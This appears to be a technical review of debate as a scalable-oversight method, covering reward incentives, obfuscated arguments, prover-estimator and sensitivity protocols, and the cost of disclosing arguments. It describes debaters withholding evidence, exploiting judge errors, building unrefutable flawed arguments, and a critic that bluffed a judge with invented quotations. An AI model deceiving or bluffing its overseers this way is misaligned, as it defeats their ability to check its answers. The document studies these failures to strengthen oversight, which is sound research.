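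With *p* as the reward, the leading Alice stands to gain 0.10 or lose 0.35, so she should speak only if the chance of success is above 78%. With log-odds, she stands to gain 0.81 or lose 1.59, so she should speak if the chance is above 66%. The log-odds reward rises faster as the judge approaches certainty. Moving the judge from 0.90 to 0.99 is worth as much as moving it from 0.45 to 0.90, so a leading debater has a reason to keep adding evidence after the result is no longer in doubt. But a debater below 0.50 loses heavily by falling further behind, so it has a reason to stay quiet.

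The same steepness makes the log-odds reward risky to train on. If the judge is wrongly 99.99% sure of Alice, her reward is 9.21, more than six times her reward when the judge is 80% sure. A few overconfident verdicts could outweigh many careful ones, and a debater could get more reward by finding whatever makes the judge overconfident than by winning ordinary debates.

The reward can affect a model even if the model doesn't do this arithmetic. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes a method that generates two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate, then plays the debate on from each to estimate how confident the judge would be in that side at the end. It trains the model to prefer the speech with the higher estimate, more strongly if the difference is larger. If a speech containing Alice's risky argument leads to 0.765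 on average and one without it leads to 0.80, this method will gradually teach her to leave the argument out.

### Why the debater's forecast can differ from the judge's probability

Alice expects the judge's confidence in her to go from 0.80 to an average of 0.765. But a judge who follows Bayes' rule must expect its future probability to average out at its present one, because if it expected the argument to lower its confidence on average, it should have lowered it already. For outcomes of 0.90 and 0.45 to average 0.80, the judge would have to give the 0.90 outcome a chance of about 78%. Alice gives it 70%, so she and the judge must disagree about something.

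Alice and the judge may disagree about whether her answer is right. Suppose they agree on the argument's chance of success if her answer is right and on its chance if her answer is wrong. The judge's figures then imply that these chances are 87.5% and about 39%. If Alice knew that she was right, she would expect the argument to leave the judge at 0.84 on average, and she would gain by disclosing it. She would expect 0.625 if she knew that she was wrong, and would withhold it. Her actual forecast of a 70% chance of success corresponds to being about 64% confident in her answer.

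Under the probability reward, *p*, a debater therefore expects to gain from disclosing evidence exactly when it is more confident in its answer than the judge is, as long as the two agree on how the evidence is likely to turn out if the answer is right and if it is wrong. New evidence then tends to come from the side with better reason to think it is right. The win-or-lose reward lacks this property. Even if Alice knew that she was right, disclosing her argument would lower her chance of winning from 100% to 87.5%, so she would withhold a good argument for a true answer. Under the log-odds reward, she would disclose the argument if she were at least 56% confident, well below the judge's 80%.

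Alice may also expect a particular argument to fail even though she is sure of her answer. For example, the report she wants to cite may contain a damaging paragraph that Bob has read. If she withholds the argument for that reason, her silence gives the judge little information about which answer is right.

A third possibility is that the judge doesn't follow Bayes' rule. If it distrusts technical arguments or gives too much weight to quotations, a debater can learn to predict its mistakes. A debater that expects to gain by speaking may then be exploiting one of these mistakes. Alice's forecast can also be wrong, particularly early in training, when she has seen few replies from Bob.

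### Paying a critic for the right verdict

In proposer-critic debate, a constant-sum reward benefits the critic only when the judge rejects the proposer's answer. When the proposer, Alice, was right, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained, Bob, could earn a high reward only by misleading the judge.

When developers know the correct answers, they can use them to reward Bob differently. Kenton and colleagues tested two such rewards, with a fixed Gemini 2.5 Flash model writing Alice's solutions so that only Bob was learning. In one test, they rewarded Bob for classifying each solution correctly, regardless of the judge's opinion. In the other, they rewarded him when the judge reached the correct verdict, so he had to support Alice when she was right and refute her when she was wrong.

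Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, including solutions he had not seen in training. When his reward depended on convincing the judge, he improved only slowly, although the two rewards measure success at different tasks and their values aren't directly comparable. Kenton and colleagues suggest that he may have improved slowly because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or because the judge was too resistant to persuasion.

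The easier reward depends only on the critic's own classification, so the critic can write "wrong" and stop. It gets no extra reward for explaining the error, which is a drawback in a method that depends on disclosure. Rewarding the critic when the judge reaches the correct verdict does reward an explanation, but only one that this judge accepts. Both rewards also need labels for the training questions, and developers who have labels can use them to train Alice directly. In debate, developers would use the labels to train a critic on questions with known answers and then rely on it where the answers are unknown.

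Without labels, letting the critic choose its side can again give the debaters a reason to cooperate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic may agree or disagree with the proposer, so both can win or both can lose. The experiments tested the accuracy of the judge's verdicts and did not train the debaters. If a developer trained them by rewarding the proposer when the judge accepted its answer and the critic when the judge shared its view, the two would do best when the critic persuasively endorsed every answer. Rewarding the critic according to correct labels would remove its gain from endorsing wrong answers.

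The same paper argues that false acceptances are more worrying than false rejections, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces the proposer's flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a deserved reward. On the three model pairings where debate helped, it lowered the rate of false acceptances by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, and the rate of false rejections hardly changed. In constant-sum training, though, a false rejection both withholds a reward from Alice and rewards Bob for the critique that misled the judge.

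### Measuring how much honesty pays

Researchers usually test debate by measuring how often the judge is right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this is the wrong measure for a method meant to train honest models. It proposes the *agent score difference*, which compares the score a model would get by arguing for the true answer with the score it would get by arguing for the false one.

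To compute it, they run the procedure twice on the same question. In the first run, they tell the model to argue for the true answer and record the probability the judge gives that answer, *p*ᵀ. In the second, they tell it to argue for the false answer and record the probability the judge gives that one, *p*ᶠ. The score is

log *p*ᵀ − log *p*ᶠ

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to one, because they come from separate runs where the judge heard different arguments.

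In this example, the judge sides with the model both times. If a coin flip decided which answer the model defended, as in consultancy, the judge would be right only half the time. But the model earns more by telling the truth, so training on this reward would push it weakly toward honesty.

A judge can also be accurate when the reward doesn't encourage honesty. Sudhir and colleagues imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, where the model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it completely. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be highly accurate. But the model would earn as much for lying as for telling the truth, so the agent score difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0. The judge's accuracy would depend entirely on the model's existing honesty, which the reward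 would do nothing to preserve.

In a debate where two identical models speak simultaneously, the measures agree because switching which answer the model defends only swaps the two speakers. The judge sees the same arguments in both runs, so *p*ᶠ equals 1 − *p*ᵀ and the agent score difference is the judge's log-odds for the true answer. In consultancy, no opponent argues the other side, so the judge can see completely different arguments in the two runs. Sudhir and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of comparing debate with consultancy on accuracy alone.

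They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and three stronger models as the agents, some with a calculator. To avoid infinite logarithms, they reported a version based on squared errors. In their formula for this version, the squares cancel and leave 2(*p*ᵀ − *p*ᶠ), so the highest possible score is 2.

| Procedure | Average score | Implied gap between *p*ᵀ and *p*ᶠ |
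|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone, with the model paid for matching its belief | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate gave honesty the largest advantage, but most of that advantage was also present when the judge answered alone. Consultancy did much worse than having the judge read a single argument. Sudhir and colleagues think this is because the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to manipulate it. The experiment was small and used prompts to produce honest and dishonest behaviour, so the lies may have been weaker than those a model would learn in training. An average can also hide rare questions where lying earns a very high reward, and Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work examine the worst cases.

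Changing from logarithms to squared errors can also change which procedure scores higher. Suppose one procedure gives a truthful model a 0.9 probability of being believed and a lying model 0.5, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The first has the larger gap in probability, 0.4 against 0.3. The second has the larger logarithmic score, 1.39 against 0.59, because its truthful model is four times as likely to be believed as its lying one. To find out how strongly training will favour honesty, researchers need to calculate the difference between honest and dishonest models in the reward they will use.

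The agent score difference compares a debater's score for defending the truth with its score for defending a falsehood, so it doesn't measure what a truthful debater leaves out. If Alice defends the true answer and stops at 0.80 because her next argument is too risky, the measure still shows an advantage for honesty, even though the judge never hears that argument.

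## Keeping debaters from winning with arguments nobody can check

A debater who discloses an argument usually takes a risk, because the opponent may find a way to use it. But a debater can sometimes disclose an argument with hundreds of steps at no risk, even though one step is false. If neither side can tell which step is wrong, the opponent has no specific step to attack.

### How a false argument escapes refutation

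Barnes and Christiano reported such *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update* (2020), after further debates between people about physics. By then, they had rules against evasion and shifting definitions, but these don't help. Cross-examination exposes debaters who change their story, but debaters with an obfuscated argument can answer every question consistently because they don't know where their mistake is.

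Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has publicly identified. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks some number *X* and argues that there are no factors below *X* and none above it. Bob can run the test and know that she is wrong, but to choose which half of her argument to attack, he has to know where a factor lies. Alice can then divide the half he picks in the same way, and if Bob could reliably choose correctly at every split, he could factor the number.

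Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and give little weight to Bob's failure to find one. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no easy way to distinguish these from honest arguments. To build one, a debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process many times, without needing to know which sub-claims are false.

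Checking steps at random rarely exposes such an argument. If one of its 1,000 steps is false and the judge checks 10, the chance of finding it is 1%. The judge would have to check 500 steps for an even chance. Finding ten sound steps is also weak evidence that the rest are sound. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to have one false step or none, those ten checks would lower the probability of a false step only from 50% to 49.7%.

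An honest debater may also need a long argument. Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of one for a physics question and had about 30 claims before they had expanded half of it. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, and they thought that much confidence was probably unreasonable. Even if 30 claims each independently had a 99% chance of being true, there would be only a 74% chance that all of them were.

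The judge therefore sees almost the same thing in both cases. One debater presents a long argument, and the other says it contains a mistake but can't say where. If the rules favour the first debater, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument. If they favour the second, a dishonest debater can defeat any long, correct argument by claiming it has a hidden mistake.

The 2018 PSPACE theorem avoided this difficulty by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the conclusion were false. This requires the argument to be short, or robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

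### Writing out the whole argument

Barnes and Christiano observed that debaters can write out their arguments in full if there is enough computing power to check every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* turns this idea into a protocol with guarantees. In the protocol's basic form, a debate has three steps.

1. Alice gives an answer and writes out the complete argument for it, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
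2. Bob goes through the argument and points to a step he says is false.
3. The judge rules on that step, and the ruling decides the debate.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one of her steps must be false, and Bob can find it by checking them one at a time. She can't hide a mistake inside a large sub-claim that nobody has expanded. This keeps the honest side's work polynomial, but the debaters must still write out and check every step.

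Doubly-efficient debate can require much more work than ordinary recursive debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using an example in which Alice has written a large change to a program. In a recursive debate, Bob might question one function, then one library that the function calls, then the version of that library in use. The judge has to check only the version number. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice must first document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

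The amount of writing grows quickly with the depth of the argument. If a claim rests on ten sub-claims, each of these on ten more, and so on for six levels, the bottom level has a million sub-claims. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that doubly-efficient debate would let the judge rule on just one of them, but the debaters would still have to deal with all million, which they consider infeasible in most cases.

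The judge's work hardly grows as the problem gets larger. In the circuit protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time*, doubling the number of gates adds only one bit to what the judge reads, but it doubles the record that the debaters must write out and check. Debate is limited here by the honest debater's ability to say where the judge should look, rather than by the judge's attention.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

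*Prover-estimator debate* is still recursive, so the debaters expand only one branch of the argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The debate has six steps.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or no, and Alice receives a small reward if it matches her answer.
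2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, about right or too low. She then offers a fixed number of sub-claims that together settle the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false, and a rule works out what this implies for the claim above. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The amount depends on the size of the difference.
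5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. The possible rewards grow by a fixed factor at each level.
6. At the last level, the judge rules on the remaining sub-claim. Alice gains or loses according to the difference between the ruling and Bob's probability.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. Apart from the small reward in step 1, Alice can gain only by showing that Bob's probabilities are inconsistent with each other or with the judge.

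An obfuscated argument doesn't help Alice do this. Suppose her argument has ten sub-claims, each with ten parts, and each part has ten steps. All 1,000 steps must be true for the conclusion to hold, and one is false. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He doesn't know which sub-claim contains the mistake, so he says that exactly one does and gives each a 0.9 chance of being true, which is consistent with his 0 for the conclusion. Alice picks a sub-claim, and he gives each of its ten parts 0.99. She picks one of these parts, and he gives each of its ten steps 0.999.

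Suppose Alice picks one of these last steps and says that 0.999 is too low. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the judge finds the step true and she gains 0.001. In the remaining case, the step is false and she loses 0.999, so on average she gains nothing. Under the earlier recursive rules, Bob would have needed to choose the faulty branch three times in a row, which would happen by luck once in 1,000 debates.

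Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can give probabilities that she can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. He doesn't have to solve the sub-claims, because the proof constructs his probabilities by repeatedly running Alice's strategy and correcting any errors it can detect. This takes more computing power than Alice uses, but the bound on the extra amount depends mainly on how precise Bob must be and how many sub-claims she offers at once. The bound grows quickly with the number of sub-claims, because Bob must assign a probability to every combination. For *q* sub-claims it contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion when there are ten. The result is therefore useful only when each step has very few sub-claims.

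### Why a true argument also has to be robust

Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. If all 1,000 steps are sound, he can still claim one of them is false and give each step at the bottom a 0.999 probability of being true. Alice knows he is wrong about the conclusion by the largest possible amount, but the judge's ruling will expose an error of only 0.001.

The protocol therefore needs arguments in which Bob can't spread a large error about the conclusion thinly over the sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition *ρ-stability*. Suppose each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable at that point if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are correlated.

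For example, suppose a claim is true if at least two of three sub-claims are true. All three are true, but Bob gives the claim a probability of only 0.30. To be consistent, he must allow a 0.70 chance that at least two sub-claims are false. He does best by spreading this chance evenly over the three possible pairs, which still lowers the probability of each sub-claim to about 0.53. Alice picks any of them, the judge confirms it, and she gains about 0.47. Here ρ is 1.5, because an error of 0.70 about the conclusion requires an error of at least 0.70/1.5 about some sub-claim. If the claim instead required ten sub-claims to all be true, ρ would be 10, and Bob would need to lower the probability of each by only 0.07.

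An error can therefore shrink by a factor of up to ρ at each level, so the protocol compensates by multiplying the rewards by ρ at each level. The results for a debate with *d* levels of sub-claims are as follows.

- **Honest prover:** If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable throughout, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- **Any prover:** Against a suitable Bob, Alice's average reward is at most (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹ + η, where η is an error that Bob can reduce by doing more work.

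Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could therefore judge from Alice's average reward whether training had worked. But with ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256, or about 0.004, while the judge's final ruling alone can move her reward by as much as 1. Developers would need very many debates to detect such a small difference. If ρ rises to 10, the guarantee falls to 0.0001. The bound on Bob's work grows with 1/η², so reducing η in proportion would make the bound about 1,500 times larger.

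An earlier preprint defined the stability condition using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version uses the definition above, which limits the probability of error in each sub-claim separately.

Alice must also be able to answer the sub-claims herself, a requirement that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call *provability*. In an online comment, Irving explains why stability alone isn't enough. A mathematician can re-encode a problem so that there is always plenty of independent evidence for the answer, which can provide stability. Without provability, this trick would seem to make almost any argument acceptable, even if no debater could work out whether the new evidence was true.

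If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept losing these correct answers because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and an honest Bob can still defeat the false ones. Alice needs only one stable argument, which gives her a reason to disclose supporting evidence she might otherwise have left out. If she is defending a program, she should supply enough reliable tests that together they support it, even if Bob doubts each one.

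### Rejecting fragile arguments and checking the rest at random

Li and colleagues replace Bob's probabilities with a simpler procedure. In their example, an AI system has written a paper in quantitative social science, and Alice defends one of the paper's modelling assumptions. The judge will accept the assumption if most papers in the literature are correct and support it. Each sub-claim is that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

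Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, support the assumption. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 sub-claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of choosing a false one. If Alice lists two thirds of any number of papers, the chance is at least 1/4, because at most half of all the papers support the assumption, so she must have falsely listed at least a sixth of them. Ten independent picks from the 66 would catch Alice about 95% of the time.

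If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob would have only a 2% chance of picking it. The protocol lets Bob show that the argument is this fragile, and Alice then loses without anyone checking a paper.

| Papers Alice says support her | False claims needed to overturn the majority | Bob's chance of picking one of them | Sensitivity |
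|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the *fractional block sensitivity*, which measures how easily errors in the sub-claims can overturn the conclusion. In this example, it is one divided by Bob's chance of success. If the developers set a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers.

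The general definition works for any rule that combines sub-claims into a conclusion. A set of sub-claims is a *sensitive block* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob assigns each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition:

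minimise Σ*t*ᵢ, subject to Σ*t*ᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive block.

Any 17 of Alice's 66 papers form a sensitive block, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the weights total 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues show that this measure is equivalent to the 2025 stability condition, so their protocol handles the same class of problems.

1. Alice gives her answer to the question.
2. She breaks it into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Under an agreed rule, her answers must imply her claim, or she loses.
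3. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it exceeds the limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for that sub-claim.
5. After *d* levels, the judge rules on the sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer to it.

To prove this, suppose Alice's claim is false. Correcting all of her false answers to the sub-claims would change the conclusion, so these answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at each level, so Alice loses a debate over a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*.

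With ρ = 4 and three levels, this chance is 1/64. Alice could lie and still win 98% of single debates, so one debate gives her little reason to be honest. About 190 debates on the same question would catch her with 95% probability, and she would lose if the judge ruled against her in any of them. Examining every step in three levels of 99 sub-claims would take 970,299 checks.

The protocol saves nothing on arguments where every sub-claim must be true. Such an argument with *q* sub-claims has sensitivity *q*, so random picks do no better than searching the whole argument. When Alice miscounted the primes below 16, both halves of her claim had to be right at each of four levels. If Bob had chosen between the halves at random instead of using the true counts, he might have followed the mistake to the end in only one of 16 debates.

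### How much the sensitivity protocol assumes

The proof assumes the judge is never wrong about a sub-claim. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true sub-claims. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of 190 debates about 85% of the time. The developers could allow her a few losses, but she would lose 1% of debates on average and a liar might lose only about 2.5%, so they would need many more debates to tell the two apart.

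Honest mistakes cause a similar problem. If Alice is right about the literature but wrong about one of her 66 papers, ten random picks will find the mistake about 14% of the time, and she will then lose even though her conclusion is true. She can reduce this risk by not counting papers she is unsure of. Under his weights, Bob never picks a paper that she says doesn't support her, so wrongly leaving one out doesn't hurt her as long as enough others remain.

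The proof also assumes that true sub-claims always lead to a true conclusion. If Alice could choose which 99 papers to list, she might leave out 60 that disagree with her. Every sub-claim could then be true and the conclusion false, and Bob's random picks would never reveal it. Li and colleagues require the agreed rule to reject such a list and assume that a person can easily verify that it does. The protocol catches false statements, but only this rule can protect against withheld evidence.

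### Honesty that doesn't depend on the opponent

In the sensitivity protocol, honesty is a *dominant* strategy for both Alice and Bob, meaning it is each player's best choice whatever the other does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every debate regardless of Bob's strategy. If her answer is wrong, Bob will almost certainly expose it over enough debates by following his procedure, whatever she does.

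The 2025 protocol gives a weaker guarantee. It relies on a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply to it. Alice has to commit first, because the proof constructs Bob's probabilities from her strategy. For every dishonest strategy Alice could choose, Bob has a strategy that defeats it, but he may need a different one each time. If she changes her tactics during training, Bob may have to learn new estimates.

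The random procedure doesn't become outdated in this way. It also doesn't rely on practice in refuting lies, which Irving and colleagues feared honest debaters would lack. Bob only has to solve a standard optimisation problem and draw a random number. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training much more stable, but their paper contains proofs and no experiments.

Their guarantee also applies to each question separately. The 2025 result concerns the average over a set of questions, so Alice could be wrong about every question on a topic that made up only 1% of the set. Under the sensitivity protocol, Bob has the same minimum chance of exposing a wrong answer on that topic as on any other.

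Bob gains this reliability by giving up most of what an opponent was supposed to contribute. He needs to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know anything about the papers. Even if he knows which one Alice has misrepresented, he must still pick one at random. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

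### A limit on what any protocol can achieve

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*. Such a protocol can obtain a person's judgement on a particular question, but can't use any knowledge of how the person reaches it.

The proof makes the task as easy as possible by combining the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker. The checker sees the whole argument at once, can question Alice freely, and can choose each question for the human judge after hearing the previous answers. The proof assumes that every step at the bottom of the argument is a separate question and that the sensitivity at each level is at least ρ.

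They show that, for any checker that asks for at most *m* judgements, another possible set of human judgements would make the conclusion false while changing only the answers to a few questions the checker seldom asks. The checker's chance of accepting the argument differs between the original and changed judgements by at most *m*/ρ*ᵈ*.

For the argument with 1,000 steps, arranged in three levels of ten, ρ*ᵈ* is 1,000. A checker that asks for ten judgements can therefore improve its chance of rejecting the false version by at most one percentage point, which is what it would gain by checking ten steps at random. To be right 95% of the time on both the true and false versions, it would need at least 900 judgements. Within this model, debaters can make a long argument checkable only by making it robust, as Barnes and Christiano had suspected.

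A protocol might escape the limit by using more information about the judgements. Elsewhere in computer science, a verifier can do much more when it can use the code that produces the answers, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement this way. They also discuss a result by Chen, Kalai and Xi that assumes the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, a case the lower bound doesn't cover either. Barnes and Christiano suggest looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. An honest debater would then have to convince the judge that its argument belonged to that class, so that the opponent's failure to find a mistake would be evidence that there was none.

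### Irving and Yudkowsky on the difficulty of the problem

At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, on how hard it will be to align very capable AI. They also discussed the plans of Resolution, a new organisation where Irving is now chief scientist, before turning to scalable oversight in detail. According to the transcript by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that *superalignment*, the alignment of systems much more capable than people, was probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

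The theorems don't settle this disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is about what institutions can achieve, and even a sound protocol would help only if developers could meet its conditions and chose to use it. The lower bound doesn't establish his view either, because it allows for robust arguments and for methods that don't treat human judgement as a black box.

Experiments haven't yet shown how often trained debaters would produce obfuscated arguments. In his online comment, Irving says scalable oversight experiments since the original work have been too underpowered to detect the problem. He hopes for more debate experiments with human participants and more datasets designed to probe for obfuscated arguments.

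## Working out what it costs a debater to reveal an argument

Disclosing an obfuscated argument does little to help the opponent, who can't find the step to attack. Most arguments help the opponent more, so a debater has to weigh an argument's effect on the judge against the replies it makes possible. The *cost of disclosure* measures how much those replies hurt the debater. It is the debater's expected reward if the opponent could not use the argument, minus its expected reward when the opponent can.

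### What the cost includes

Suppose Alice has just stated an argument, and consider two ways the debate could continue. In one, Bob reads the argument and can use it. In the other, the judge reads it, but Bob gets a transcript with the argument blanked out. If *V*(open) and *V*(blanked) are Alice's expected rewards in the two cases, the cost is

*C* = *V*(blanked) − *V*(open)

The judge has heard the argument either way, so the difference comes only from what Bob does with it. Developers could estimate *C* by replaying the debate many times from this point with each transcript and comparing Alice's average rewards.

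Alice should disclose the argument whenever the direct benefit of disclosing it is larger than *C*, even when *C* is high. That benefit is *V*(blanked) − *W*, where *W* is what she would earn by withholding the argument.

### Why the cost is never negative in a zero-sum debate

Bob can always ignore what he has read. Every strategy he could follow with the blanked transcript is therefore still available to him with the full one, along with some new ones. Call the smaller set of strategies *B* and the larger set *B*⁺. Whatever Alice does next,

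min over *B*⁺ of Alice's expected reward ≤ min over *B* of Alice's expected reward

because adding options to a set can't raise its minimum. In a zero-sum debate, Bob's best strategy is the one that gives Alice the least, so these minimums are what she should expect. The inequality holds for each strategy Alice might choose, including her best one, so *V*(open) can't exceed *V*(blanked). The same proof works for any constant-sum reward. If the debaters have private information, it applies to Alice's average over everything the two of them might know, and she could still gain in a particular case.

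The result can fail when the debaters' rewards don't add up to a constant. Under the log-probability reward, two debaters with equal chances of winning each get a higher average reward if the judge stays undecided than if it becomes nearly certain of one side. Bob will therefore use Alice's argument to confuse the judge if he can, and Alice will gain too, so her cost of revealing the argument is negative. With the probability *p* as the reward, she would average 0.50 in both cases and the cost would be zero.

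The proof also assumes that both debaters play as well as possible. Early in training, Bob may reply so badly that he helps Alice, so developers could measure a negative cost. Finally, the judge must treat Bob's silence the same way whether or not he saw the argument. A judge who draws conclusions from silence, like those in economists' disclosure games, might hold it against Bob that he could have replied and didn't.

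A debater who plans ahead already accounts for what she loses by disclosing an argument. Alice's reward depends on the final verdict, which comes after Bob has replied, so when she predicts her reward from disclosing an argument, she is predicting *V*(open). A training method that continues the debate from each of two alternative speeches also accounts for the loss, because the continuations include Bob's replies. If developers also subtracted *C* from her reward, they would count the loss twice. A debater whose reward came from the judge's opinion immediately after each speech would not account for the loss.

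### A worked example

Suppose Alice's reward is the judge's final probability that she is right, which now stands at 0.50. She has an argument that will raise it to 0.70 if Bob can't answer. If he finds a reply, which happens with probability *q*, it will fall to 0.40. By disclosing the argument, she can expect

0.70(1 − *q*) + 0.40*q* = 0.70 − 0.30*q*

If Bob could not use the argument, she would get 0.70 by disclosing it. His possible use of it lowers this by 0.30*q*. Withholding the argument would leave her at 0.50, so she should disclose it when *q* is below 2/3.

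Now suppose she has a sound argument that Bob can answer 20% of the time and a misleading one that he can answer 80% of the time.

| Argument | Chance of a reply | Cost of disclosure | Expected reward if disclosed | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.64 | Disclose |
| Break-even | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Indifferent |
| Misleading | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.46 | Withhold |

The two arguments would persuade the judge equally if Bob said nothing. Alice withholds the misleading one because she expects him to answer it, and she would withhold it even if she cared only about winning.

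A judge following Bayes' rule would put the chance of a reply at the break-even point, so Alice reveals her argument when she thinks a reply is less likely than the judge does.

This depends on Bob having a turn left. If Alice speaks last, *q* is zero for both arguments, and the misleading one earns her 0.70.

### When the judge accepts bad rebuttals

So far, the judge has been able to recognise a good reply. A weaker judge may also accept a bad one. Suppose that whenever Bob has no good reply, he tries a bad one, and the judge accepts it with probability *s*. If the judge sees through it, Alice stays at 0.70. Her chance of ending at 0.40 is now

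*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*

If the judge accepts half of all bad rebuttals, the sound argument has a 60% chance of failing. The cost of revealing it triples to 0.18, but Alice can still expect 0.52. Once the judge accepts more than about 58% of bad rebuttals, she does better by withholding it. If the judge accepts more than two thirds of them, even an argument with no good rebuttal isn't worth revealing.

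A judge can also fail to recognise good replies, so a debater loses less by using misleading arguments. The table shows what Alice can expect from disclosing each argument to different judges.

| Good replies the judge accepts | Bad replies the judge accepts | Sound argument | Misleading argument | What Alice discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.64 | 0.46 | Only the sound one |
| All | 50% | 0.52 | 0.43 | Only the sound one |
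| All | 60% | 0.496 | 0.424 | Neither |
| 50% | None | 0.67 | 0.58 | Both |
| 50% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | Both |

If the judge accepts a share *g* of good replies and a share *s* of bad ones, a debater loses 0.18(*g* − *s*) more by revealing the misleading argument than by revealing the sound one. The loss from disclosure therefore discourages misleading arguments more than sound ones only to the extent that the judge can tell good replies from bad. In the last row the judge can't, so the debater loses the same amount by revealing either argument.

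These acceptance rates are made up for illustration, but Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge had the same kind of fault, and their critic learned to bluff it with invented quotations. A judge could encourage debaters to disclose sound arguments by penalising failed bluffs. If the judge moved to 0.80 instead of staying at 0.70 when it saw through a bad reply, Alice would still disclose the sound argument as long as the judge accepted less than about 69% of bad rebuttals.

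### Private arguments as an advantage

Researchers in formal argumentation, which models disputes mathematically, were studying what a participant should reveal well before anyone proposed training AI systems by debate. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) uses a courtroom example from Satoh and Takahashi. The police have found a murder suspect's ID card near the scene, and he says someone stole it. The prosecutor replies that nobody else was near the scene at the time. The suspect says he was at facility A. But facility A admits nobody without an ID card, so the prosecutor can now argue that he must still have had his.

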